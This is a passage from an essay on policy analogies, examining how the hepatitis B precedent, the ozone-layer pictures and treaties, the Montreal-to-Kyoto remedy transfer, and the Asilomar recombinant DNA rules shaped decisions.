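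The objection is weaker against what CDC did in 1982. Hospital staff had to decide how to handle needles before anyone knew the cause of AIDS. Without hepatitis B, they would have needed another model, perhaps one that treated every patient as a danger to the whole ward. CDC also borrowed a claim that it could quickly check against new cases. If AIDS spread through blood, it should appear in transfusion patients outside the known risk groups, and CDC reported a suspected case of this kind within five weeks of the November notice. The belief that COVID-19 would fade as SARS had could be checked that early only by asking whether the conditions that made SARS stoppable were present again.

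## Pictures and precedents in ozone policy, 1970 to 1987

CDC could check its comparison of AIDS with hepatitis B within weeks, because new cases kept arriving. People who feared for the ozone layer in the 1970s and early 1980s couldn't test their predictions this way, because the harm they expected was invisible and decades away, and most of their evidence came from computer models. They described the ozone layer first as a shield, then as a cloth wearing thin, and finally as having a hole. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the main ozone-depleting chemicals by half. Writers on the treaty still disagree about how much these pictures influenced it.

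### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers put in spray cans, refrigerators and foams because they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. They are so stable that they survive the lower atmosphere and drift up to the stratosphere, where stronger ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen. The chlorine then gives up that atom to a loose oxygen atom and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy thousands of ozone molecules, and CFCs already in the air keep releasing chlorine for decades.

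Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, later told the Senate that Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone proposed the chain reaction in 1973 while studying emissions from NASA rockets (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as a large source of chlorine.

### Aircraft, shield and spray can

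Americans had already argued about ozone before Rowland and Molina warned about CFCs. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* traces the political concern to the early 1970s, when the country was debating a fleet of supersonic airliners whose exhaust might damage the ozone layer. Rowland and Molina therefore did not first have to persuade people that the layer mattered or that human activity could harm it.

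The aircraft were a good precedent for CFCs in one respect, since the nitrogen oxides in their exhaust also destroy ozone in a chain reaction. But a government could prevent the damage by not building the planes, whereas CFCs were already in millions of homes. Aircraft exhaust also enters the stratosphere directly. CFCs take years to get there, so their damage would continue long after people stopped using them.

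The picture of a shield linked a remote gas to skin cancer, which people feared. It also suggested a solid barrier at a fixed height, but sunlight constantly makes and destroys ozone, and the amount overhead changes from day to day. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) saw a similar problem with the word "layer". Its *Draft Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, with Commentary* (1982) warned that talk of depleting the layer led less informed people to assume that preventing depletion would prevent all harm. Ozone also affects temperature, so moving it to a different height could change the climate even if the total stayed the same. UNEP sensibly kept the familiar term but defined it as all the ozone above the earth's surface.

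The spray can gave the problem a familiar cause, and it was easy to give up. Companies could already offer roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans that used butane, as Grundmann (2018) points out in *Ozone and climate governance*. Benedick credits consumers with collapsing the American market for CFC sprays between 1976 and 1978, before any regulation. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential uses.

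As well as propelling sprays, CFCs cooled refrigerators and cars, filled insulating foam and cleaned electronic circuit boards, and these other uses were growing. People who thought of ozone loss as a spray-can problem could overlook them and believe they had dealt with it. UNEP's *Report of the Working Group* (1983) records a Swedish expert's warning that growth in other uses could outweigh the cuts in aerosols. Substitutes for those uses would take much longer to find, and shoppers could not avoid the solvents that factories used to clean circuit boards.

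### A cloth wearing thin

According to Grundmann, people at first compared ozone loss to a fabric slowly becoming threadbare. The image of a little wear each year was a reasonable fit for the models of the time, which predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions. It also gave people a reason to act before anything had visibly gone wrong.

But people who picture the ozone layer as a cloth wearing thin expect to see the damage coming. Benedick explains that chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone. Once it passed about two parts per billion, ozone began to collapse every spring. American and Japanese satellites had been measuring the collapse, but by Benedick's account their computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. The programmers may not have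 had a cloth in mind, since the models themselves had led scientists to expect gradual loss. The picture only made that expectation easier to share.

### A treaty modelled on other treaties

While scientists still expected the ozone layer to thin slowly, diplomats were looking for a precedent. One candidate was the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which dealt with the pollution that causes acid rain. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2019) describes how 32 countries agreed on general principles and set up institutions to bring science and policy together. Specific cuts in pollution could follow later.

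The resemblance was partly structural, since in both cases pollution crossed borders, no country could protect itself alone, and governments disputed the science. A country that would not accept limits on its factories might still agree to share measurements. UNEP's 1982 commentary cited the 1979 convention for its provisions on cooperation and its flexible wording, under which countries would reduce pollution "as far as possible".

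The 1979 convention was a model for the ozone treaty, but probably not the only one or even the main one. It was one of more than twenty agreements and declarations that UNEP examined, more than half of which concerned the sea. The 1976 convention on the Mediterranean, for example, already had separate protocols on dumping and on pollution from land. The ozone negotiators also worked from a draft by Finland, Norway and Sweden.

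Following this pattern made delay easier. When the Nordic countries proposed controls on CFCs in 1983, some experts replied that the group should finish the general convention first. Others thought the science was too weak to justify regulation. UNEP's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985) records that governments adopted the convention on 22 March 1985. ADST, which gathers American diplomats' recollections, describes it as a simple framework that "said very little about emissions".

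Delay was also more dangerous for ozone than for acid rain. Sulphur falls out of the air within days, so acid rain eases soon after factories cut their emissions, but CFCs accumulate. But the Nordic proposal had failed to win agreement, and a treaty without controls may have been the only one available. The treaty gave governments a place to negotiate once they were more ready.

### The hole

Two months after the Vienna conference, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published their measurements from Halley Bay. Springtime ozone there had fallen about 40 per cent from its 1960s level. Grevsmühl (2017), in *A visual history of the ozone hole*, shows how carefully they designed their graphs. They compressed the time axis, which made the fall look steeper, and plotted rising CFC levels beside the falling ozone, although nobody yet knew how CFCs could have caused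 such a loss. Scientists responded quickly, but few newspapers did.

NASA then turned its satellite data, about 140,000 measurements a day, into maps of the whole southern hemisphere. Its scientists joined points of equal ozone with contour lines and coloured the areas between them, so the low values formed a closed shape over Antarctica. In November 1985 the *New York Times* printed a simplified version, with a black area at the centre, in the report that introduced the "ozone hole" to a wide audience. NASA defines the hole as the area where the total amount of ozone overhead falls below 220 Dobson units, and explains that no part of it is empty of ozone.

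The maps showed where the ozone loss was, where it ended and how large it was, so people could compare its size from one year to the next. They also made ozone elsewhere look intact, but in March 1988 an international panel reported small but significant losses over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986. Grevsmühl adds that NASA's images never included the pollutants or the places that emitted them, so viewers learned nothing from them about the role of refrigerators or solvents.

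A 1987 cover of the German magazine *Der Spiegel* presented spray cans as the cause of the ozone hole. Schröder's *How is the hole in the ozone layer?* describes the cover as a black hole in a blue sky with a giant spray can. The United States had banned most spray cans that used CFCs nine years earlier. The idea of a hole also encouraged a false belief about climate change. Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* reports that eight in ten Spaniards think the hole is the key physical cause of climate change, perhaps because they imagine that it lets in heat.

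### The insurance argument

Some supporters of controls compared them with insurance, for which people pay a small, certain amount to avoid a large, uncertain loss. Roll Call's *On environment, Shultz diverged from current GOP* (2021) reports that George Shultz, the secretary of state, recommended the treaty to President Ronald Reagan as an "insurance policy". On the website of republicEn, a campaign group, Shultz instead recalls Reagan using the phrase with scientists. Either memory may be accurate. But both come from years later, when Shultz was citing the ozone treaty to argue for action on climate change, so they are weak evidence that the comparison influenced anyone in 1987.

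Papers from 1987 are better evidence. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) publishes a memo in which the president's Council of Economic Advisers compared the costs and benefits of controls. The council estimated that freezing CFCs and then cutting them by 20 per cent would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits about 100 times the costs. A further cut of 30 per cent would save another 78,700 lives and also appeared worthwhile. The council had initially been sceptical of regulation, which probably made its conclusion more persuasive.

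A ratio that high could justify controls even if the theory was probably wrong. If the council's figure assumed the theory was right, and controls would have been useless if it was wrong, someone who gave the theory only a one-in-ten chance would still expect benefits of about ten times the costs. People buy insurance for the same reason, and the reasoning does not require proof. American law had already moved in that direction with the Clean Air Act of 1977, which let the government regulate a substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to cause harm through its effects on the stratosphere.

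The comparison with insurance was also imperfect. Cutting CFCs makes a loss less likely, as installing sprinklers does, while insurance pays people after a loss. Insurers can set prices from records of past fires, but nobody had a record of past ozone losses. A household can also insure itself whatever its neighbours do, but a country that gave up CFCs alone would bear the cost while others kept damaging the same ozone layer.

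The insurance argument was nevertheless stronger for ozone than it would have been for the swine flu programme, because companies could resume making CFCs if the theory turned out to be wrong, whereas a vaccination can't be undone. The negotiators also arranged for expert panels to reassess the science periodically so that governments could adjust the controls. This gave the treaty something close to the stopping rule that Russell Alexander had asked for in 1976.

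### What moved governments?

In the familiar account, the public learned of the ozone hole and leaders acted. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argues in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) that most people know little science and that the ozone threat reached them through "bridging metaphors" from popular culture, which might explain why they responded so strongly. Ungar explains that films and science fiction had already made people familiar with the idea of lethal rays getting through a damaged shield (quoted in The New American's *Ozone hole again in the news but minus the alarmism*). Climate change had no equivalent picture and did not feel like an immediate danger.

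Grevsmühl's history offers a better test of the pictures' effect, because it compares two ways of showing the same ozone loss. The British graphs got little press in May 1985, but NASA's maps made the hole famous within months. This suggests that the form of the picture mattered, although the maps also benefited from NASA's reputation and confirmed the British findings. Both arguments, however, are about public attention, and public alarm doesn't always change government policy.

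Benedick's testimony casts doubt on whether the ozone hole helped cause the treaty. He says most scientists considered it an anomaly during the negotiations, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. The case for controls rested on predicted global ozone loss. Proof that CFCs had caused the hole came only in March 1988, six months after the signing. Benedick had reason to emphasise this timing, because it makes the treaty look more far-sighted. Negotiators could also have worried about the hole without citing it in their arguments, and Grundmann thinks it did focus policymakers' attention. But the hole can't have started the push for controls, because the Nordic countries had proposed them two years before anyone reported it.

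Trade explains the American position more specifically. After the spray-can ban, American producers complained that their European rivals had an unfair advantage and wanted rules that applied to everyone. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls. The Rapid Transition Alliance says that DuPont, which made a quarter of the world's CFCs, backed the treaty partly because it could sell alternatives in Europe. The State Department also feared that without a treaty the courts would force the government to impose controls on American industry alone.

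European companies had the opposite interest, and the European Community led the resistance. Benedick's team once came across an official Community instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Europeans could see the same pictures of the hole as Americans, so the pictures don't explain why the two sides wanted different things.

Pielke (2012), in *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion*, goes further and argues that public opinion was not an important cause. On this view, new substitutes came before the treaty and made agreement possible. Benedick says instead that the treaty set targets beyond the best technology available and that companies then raced to meet them. Each is right about some uses of CFCs. Shoppers could buy sprays without CFCs in the 1970s, but AT&T announced a citrus-based replacement for one CFC solvent only after the signing.

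The final American decision fits none of these accounts neatly. Several members of Reagan's cabinet opposed strong controls, and opponents in the administration suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. This treated ozone loss as a matter of sunburn and ignored crops and wildlife. Benedick believes that ridicule of the idea helped bring about Reagan's decision. On 18 June 1987 Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers", and by 24 June he had approved every option that the State Department supported. The National Security Archive calls what happened in between "something of a mystery", though it thinks the economists' study must have played a major role. That study counted deaths from skin cancer, the harm that the image of ozone as a shield had made familiar, but these deaths were also easier to estimate than crop damage.

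The spray can probably did more for the treaty than the ozone hole did. It helped to bring about the American ban, which later gave American companies a reason to want international controls. Consumers who gave up hairspray in 1976 could not have planned this, and it depended on there being few CFC producers and on substitutes being within reach. The hole had its clearest effect after 1987. Once scientists had shown that CFCs caused it, governments brought forward the deadlines and extended the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90.

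## Copying a remedy: the ozone treaty as a model for climate policy

The Montreal Protocol soon became a model itself. In 1990 governments turned its 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out, and people worried about global warming hoped that a similar treaty could limit carbon dioxide. They had good reason to compare the two problems. As Grundmann points out, CFCs and greenhouse gases such as carbon dioxide stay in the air for decades and spread around the world from wherever people release them. Every delay therefore adds to the damage, and no country can solve either problem alone.

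In December 1997 governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which limited industrialised countries' emissions of six greenhouse gases. Their combined emissions were to average about 5 per cent below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. But the United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified the treaty, developing countries accepted no limits, and global emissions kept rising. Kyoto is a large-scale case of remedy transfer, which means copying a policy from one problem in the belief that it will work for another.

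### What the negotiators copied

Like the Vienna Convention of 1985, the Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments signed at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, set out principles and left binding cuts to a later protocol. Benedick (1999), in *Contrasting Approaches*, considers the climate convention much stronger than the Vienna Convention because it required industrialised countries to report on their policies and governments to review whether their commitments were adequate.

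Governments also copied the joint assessment of ozone science that about 150 scientists had begun in 1984. In the summer of 1987, while preparing for Montreal, Benedick recommended that the United States propose a similar body for climate. Some officials who usually opposed environmental rules liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. Environmental groups objected for the same reason. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was founded a year later, and Benedick thinks it has largely kept its independence.

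Many people believed the ozone assessment had succeeded because it let scientists speak "with one voice". Grundmann doubts this. The panel that confirmed a worldwide loss of ozone reported only after governments had signed the treaty. Climate scientists had longer records and agreed on the basic cause of warming, yet no comparable cuts in emissions followed. The IPCC gave governments good information, but information alone had not produced the ozone treaty either.

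National targets and timetables were probably the most consequential thing they copied. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Benedick, who was there, admits that the figure came "literally out of thin air". One per cent a year seemed reasonable, which gave 17 per cent by 2005, and the participants rounded up to 20. Campaigners and some European governments took up the number, and a bloc of small island states pursued it in the formal negotiations.

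Benedick now thinks the conference took "precisely the wrong lesson" from ozone. The first international action on CFCs was the spray-can bans that a handful of countries adopted in the late 1970s, with only loose coordination. The bans encouraged new technology and soon cut emissions by about 30 per cent, but Benedick doubts that governments would have accepted a formal target of that size. His account is unusually direct evidence that an analogy influenced a choice, because he took part and is admitting his own mistake. However, he wrote it 11 years later, when he was arguing for a different climate policy.

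### Sulphur and warheads

According to *The Wrong Trousers* (Prins and Rayner, 2007), negotiators also borrowed from two other policies. One was an American programme that let power companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Trading allowed the companies to make cuts wherever they were cheapest. At Kyoto, American negotiators won a similar system for greenhouse gases despite strong European resistance. The other policy was START, the treaty on nuclear warheads that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated between 1982 and 1991. It offered a model of verified reductions on a timetable, which negotiators applied to tonnes of gas instead of warheads.

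Prins and Rayner call these analogies "superficially proximate but structurally misleading". The sulphur programme covered one gas from one industry, and a single national authority could enforce the permits. START involved two governments that directly controlled the weapons they gave up. Prins and Rayner describe such problems as "tame", meaning complicated but with a definite end. They call climate change "wicked", because people can't agree on what the problem is or when they would have solved it.

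Their evidence is stronger for some of this borrowing than for the rest. The ozone and climate treaties match part by part, and the Americans argued openly for trading. The evidence for START's influence comes mostly from the careers of the people involved. Al Gore, the American vice-president at the time of Kyoto, and his adviser Leon Fuerth had both worked on national security, as had many of the diplomats at Rio. Their experience shows that they could have drawn on START, but the targets and timetables could have come from the ozone treaty alone.

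Calling ozone loss a "tame" problem also partly reflects hindsight. Benedick recalls that countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC production opposed strong controls, and that weeks before the Montreal meeting many well-informed observers expected no agreement. Still, people could see in 1987 that the harm would eventually stop if companies gave up making a small group of chemicals, and no one could describe an end to the climate problem so simply.

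### The two problems compared

The table compares the two problems as they stood when governments negotiated each treaty. The dollar figures come from *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, an article by the legal scholar Sunstein (2007). Sunstein took the ozone figures from late-1980s work by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and based the climate figures on a 2000 book by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Most of the other entries draw on Grundmann.

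| Feature | Ozone (Montreal, 1987) | Climate (Kyoto, 1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Five firms in four countries dominated CFC production | Every country, through energy, transport, housing and farming |
| Substitutes | On sale for sprays; in development for other uses | Nothing as cheap and convenient as fossil fuels for most uses |
| Cost to the United States | $21 billion (1985 dollars) | $325 billion (1990 dollars) |
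| Benefit to the United States if all parties complied | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Result for the United States of acting alone | Net gain of $1,352 billion | Net loss of $325 billion |
| Trade measures | Trade sanctions | None |
| End state | Stop making the chemicals and let chlorine levels fall | No agreed safe level of carbon dioxide |

On these figures, Montreal's benefits to the United States would be about 170 times its costs, while Kyoto would return less than four cents for every dollar. Sunstein doesn't endorse the exact numbers, and there are good reasons to treat them with caution. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates of the American cost of Kyoto ran from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade permits. The EPA also gave benefits in the distant future nearly as much weight as present ones, and doing the same for climate policy would make cuts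 in greenhouse gases look far more valuable. Kyoto's estimated benefit was tiny partly because the two economists expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. That is a harsh measure, since many governments saw the treaty as a first step.

The Kyoto figures also can't explain how American politicians behaved in 1997, because the book came out later. Sunstein argues that the politicians had a rough sense of how the costs compared with the benefits. That seems plausible, since even the lowest cost estimate is more than seven times the estimated benefit.

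The Montreal Protocol worked mainly because the most important country, the United States, gained from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. The skin cancers avoided at home would have justified the cost of acting alone. In many other international problems, each country does best if the others make the sacrifice, so all of them hold back and all end up worse off, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times*, a commentary on an environmental law blog, adds that the countries that made CFCs were also the likely victims. With climate change, rich countries emit the most per person, but the worst harm will probably fall on poor ones.

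The likeness that inspired the copying was therefore real, since both problems involve gases that last for decades and mix worldwide. Those properties give countries a reason to cooperate, but they don't make cooperation cheap or give any one country a reason to start. Montreal's targets coordinated cuts that the treaty's leading supporter already wanted. Kyoto's negotiators could copy the targets but could not create the same motive by treaty.

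The bargaining at Kyoto supports this view. Russia agreed to keep its emissions at their 1990 level when economic collapse had already reduced them to 70 per cent of that level. Germany accepted an 8 per cent cut, but its emissions had already fallen by 10 per cent because East German industry had closed. Benedick estimated that countries such as the United States and Japan might have had to cut emissions to 25 to 30 per cent below their projected levels. Europe and the United States had also swapped positions since the 1987 ozone negotiations, when the Europeans asked for delay. A difference in costs would explain that change, unlike a difference in attitudes to the environment.

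Prins and Rayner blame Kyoto's "top-down" design. Depledge (2022) argues in *The "top-down" Kyoto Protocol* that this common label reflects a misunderstanding. Sunstein's account partly supports her, because countries helped to set their own targets. Many of the targets required little, which was a bigger problem than any imposition from above.

Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to credible sanctions and enforcement. On this view, climate negotiators copied too little of the ozone treaty. But sanctions would have been harder to use for climate. A country could refuse to trade in CFCs at little cost to itself, whereas almost everything countries trade takes fossil fuel to make or move.

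### American politics

A common reply is that Kyoto would have failed in the Senate whatever its design. Earlier in 1997, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or set limits for industrialised countries but not for developing countries in the same period. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

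This explanation is partly tied to the analogy. Sunstein notes that Montreal would have failed the second of the Senate's tests, because it let developing countries increase their CFC use for ten years before they had to cut it. The Senate had still approved it unanimously. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes the longer deadlines, and a fund to help pay for the change, as essential to bringing in countries such as China and India.

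Letting developing countries wait did little harm to the ozone layer because, according to Benedick, industrialised countries made 98 per cent of CFCs in 1987 and used 88 per cent of them. But developing countries' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 29 to 44 per cent between 1985 and 1995. The delay was fair in both cases, since rich countries had caused most of the damage. For climate, however, it left out much of the world's emissions and gave American opponents an argument they had not had in 1987. They would probably have found other arguments, given how much they expected Kyoto to cost.

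### The parts that worked

Governments kept the framework convention after Kyoto and negotiated the Paris Agreement under it in 2015, but they gave up trying to negotiate a binding emissions target for each country. *Politicization conflicts in global climate governance* explains that Paris requires every country to submit its own plan, with more flexibility for developing countries. This change hasn't removed the problem of motive. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records that the United States' withdrawal from Paris took effect on 27 January 2026.

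The ozone treaty has also slowed global warming, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cites an estimate that the treaty avoided emissions equivalent to 135 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1990 and 2010. That figure depends on how fast CFC use would otherwise have grown, but Barrett agrees that Montreal did more to limit greenhouse gases than Kyoto did.

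Governments then began to deliberately use the ozone treaty to limit climate change. In 2007 they agreed to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced some CFCs. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* estimates that this could prevent 16 billion tonnes of emissions by 2040. In 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, governments extended the treaty to HFCs, another group of replacements, which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone.

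Kyoto had also covered HFCs, as one of its six gases. Montreal's methods suited HFCs because, as with CFCs, chemical companies make them for a limited range of uses, such as cooling, and can develop substitutes. The ozone treaty was therefore a good model for part of climate policy, but not for coal, oil and gas.

### How much the analogy explains

The ozone analogy explains the form of the climate treaties better than it explains their results. Benedick's account of Toronto suggests that the analogy led people to start with percentage cuts over a decade or two, before asking what would make governments or companies want to deliver them. It probably also made a long exemption for developing countries look safer than it was. But negotiators might have divided the treaties into a convention and protocol without the analogy, since the 1979 treaty on air pollution already worked that way.

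Prins and Rayner's claim that Kyoto wasted fifteen years assumes that governments would otherwise have used the time better. Benedick wanted them to develop cheaper energy technology first, but the governments that funded more than four-fifths of the world's public long-term energy research cut their budgets for it by 35 per cent between 1985 and 1998. Negotiating over targets may have distracted them from research, but the 35 per cent fall is counted from 1985, three years before the Toronto conference, so the ozone analogy is unlikely to be the main cause of the cuts.

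Kyoto probably failed mostly because it had to persuade countries to replace their main source of energy when the alternatives were expensive and much of the benefit would go to other people. A treaty that wasn't modeled on Montreal would have faced the same problem. The analogy contributed less to the failure, by encouraging negotiators to expect that once governments had agreed on targets, substitutes and compliance would follow as they had for CFCs.

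## Choosing the category: biotechnology as dangerous microbe, invasive species or ordinary crop

When biologists learned to join genes from different species in the early 1970s, people disagreed about what kind of hazard this was, or whether it was one at all. They could think of an altered organism as a germ that might escape from a laboratory, a foreign species that might spread through the countryside, or a new variety of an existing crop. The choice affected who would be in charge. Medical researchers and laboratory safety officers deal with germs, ecologists with invasive species, and plant breeders and departments of agriculture with crops.

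### The first experiment

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the usual method. Bacteria often carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their main set of genes. Scientists use an enzyme to cut open plasmids and cut up DNA from another organism, such as a frog. When they mix the two, some plasmids close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. A bacterium that receives such a plasmid copies it every time it divides. It is still a bacterium, since the foreign DNA usually amounts to one gene or less among thousands.

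The controversy began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that step. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

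By 1973 other scientists had found an easy way to splice almost any DNA into bacteria. In 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other used DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. They also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

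### A germ that might escape

About 150 people came to Asilomar, nearly all of them molecular biologists. In a very direct case of remedy transfer, a panel on animal viruses proposed that most of the work go ahead under rules the National Cancer Institute had already written for laboratories handling tumour viruses.

The meeting's organisers set out a broader version in the official report. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended four levels of containment, each to match the estimated risk of an experiment. The lowest followed the procedures of clinical laboratories, and the highest used facilities designed for highly infectious microbes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the recommendations as interim rules the day after the conference and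 issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. Talbot describes the four levels of physical containment, which some AI developers have since taken as a pattern for their own safety levels:

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The standard of a hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from patients |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flowing inwards through the whole laboratory |
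| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves, with further barriers around them |

Unlike most people who study dangerous germs, the scientists could also choose which organism to work with, and the planners took advantage of this difference. Most scientists put the new genes into a harmless strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which a laboratory had grown from a patient's sample in the 1920s. For riskier experiments, the guidelines required strains that scientists had weakened further, for example by making them depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature or by making them sensitive to sunlight and bile. Berg and colleagues expected these "biological barriers" to limit the spread of altered DNA more than any laboratory equipment would.

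Scientists at the conference set the level of containment for each experiment by how likely the DNA was to cause human disease. DNA from mammals and birds, especially primates, required stricter containment than DNA from frogs because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. They wanted some experiments postponed altogether, including any that used DNA from the most dangerous microbes.

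These scientists naturally thought of infection, because the experiment that started the argument involved a tumour virus and a gut bacterium. Berg also chose the participants. When Stanley Cohen, an expert on plasmids, asked to join the committee that wrote the 1974 letter, Berg reportedly answered that it would consist of cancer workers. But the analogy isn't the only explanation for laboratory rules. NIH could impose conditions on its grants without a new law, and in 1975 almost all of the work took place in laboratories.

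The comparison with dangerous microbes was sound about escape. Altered bacteria could leave a laboratory by the same routes as any others, such as in fine droplets from a centrifuge or on a researcher's hands. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs and still sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, so they could learn from hospital laboratories. It was much less clear that escaped bacteria would do any harm.

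Few people at Asilomar were qualified to judge that. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked the plasmid panel to raise their hands if they had experience with microbes that could cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little. Anderson later described the participants as "a bunch of innocents abroad". They had chosen infectious disease as their analogy but had invited hardly any experts on it.

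### Why the rules were relaxed

Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, had brought evidence to Asilomar from experiments in which people swallowed K-12. The results suggested that the strain was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid panel's report had considered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to take this in.

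In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that E. coli K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. A bacterium needs many genes working together to settle in the gut, survive there and make its host ill. After half a century in laboratories, K-12 could no longer even colonise a healthy gut, and one more gene would not restore that ability. In this respect the altered bacteria were unlike the dangerous germs for which the strictest laboratories had been built.

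Other findings supported the same conclusion. Altered bacteria usually competed poorly with unaltered ones, and similar exchanges of DNA seemed to happen in nature. Scientists using the new technique also discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that animal cells can remove but bacteria can't. A bacterium that picked up such a gene directly from an animal would therefore probably not make the animal's protein.

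NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, lowering the required containment for most experiments and exempting the safest ones. It then revised the guidelines about every three months. In April 1979 it proposed a programme of experiments to measure the remaining risks. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists most cloning in *E. coli* K-12 as exempt, but not cloning with DNA from the more dangerous microbes.

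The organisers of Asilomar had expected something like this. They wrote that standards should be strict at first and change as scientists learned more, and they called for yearly meetings to reassess the risks. Their plan was not quite a stopping rule, because they didn't specify what evidence would justify a change, but it made somebody responsible for asking whether the standards should change. In the spring of 1976, officials in the same federal department committed to vaccinating the whole country against swine flu without arranging any such review.

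### Did Asilomar work?

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) reports that Asilomar and the pause before it are widely seen as a success. According to Berg, academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause. Research then resumed under agreed rules. By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot knew of no case of harm. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) writes that people who use insulin should be grateful for both genetic engineering and Asilomar, because altered microbes now make the drug.

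The lack of accidents doesn't show that the containment was needed, because if K-12 was harmless, laboratories would have been just as safe with looser rules. Fredrickson, who issued the guidelines as director of NIH and so had a stake in their reputation, argues that nobody should judge the conference by the safety record or the benefits that followed, because the participants could not have known about either. The better argument for the conference is that the scientists chose a precaution they could undo. They overestimated the danger from K-12, but they lost mostly time and money, and they corrected much of the mistake within four years.

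Fredrickson summarises the policy analyst Sheldon Krimsky's list of the conference's faults. Krimsky criticised how the organisers chose participants, reached decisions and handled dissent, what they allowed people to discuss, and how little part the public had. On the last morning Berg called for a vote on a statement that the organisers had written overnight, and Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Only four or five people voted against the statement. Krimsky thought the organisers could have asked health organisations to nominate experts in infectious disease, and consulted environmental groups and workplace safety organisations. He admitted that doing so would have risked losing control of the issues.

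Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, goes further, arguing that the disputes ended because of pressure from governments, companies, scientists and other interests, not because anyone had resolved the technical problems. A comparison of Britain and the United States gives this some support. Scientists in both countries were reading the same research, but British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978. Trade unions representing laboratory workers had seats on the British advisory committee. After 1978, worries about foreign competition helped bring the two countries' policies closer.

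Still, the finding about K-12 was a good reason to relax the rules for K-12, whoever stood to gain. Wright's argument is stronger for decisions that went beyond that finding. The experts at Falmouth had not shown that every other host was safe, or that it was safe to grow altered microbes in factory tanks or spray them on fields. Commercial interests could have more influence on those questions because the evidence did less to settle them.

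### What the comparison left out

If the hazard is seen as an infection that might escape from a laboratory, other uses of the technology seem to be someone else's responsibility. The conference did not discuss biological weapons. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that people thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely dealt with them. That was a serious misjudgement, because the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, was secretly expanding its weapons programme.

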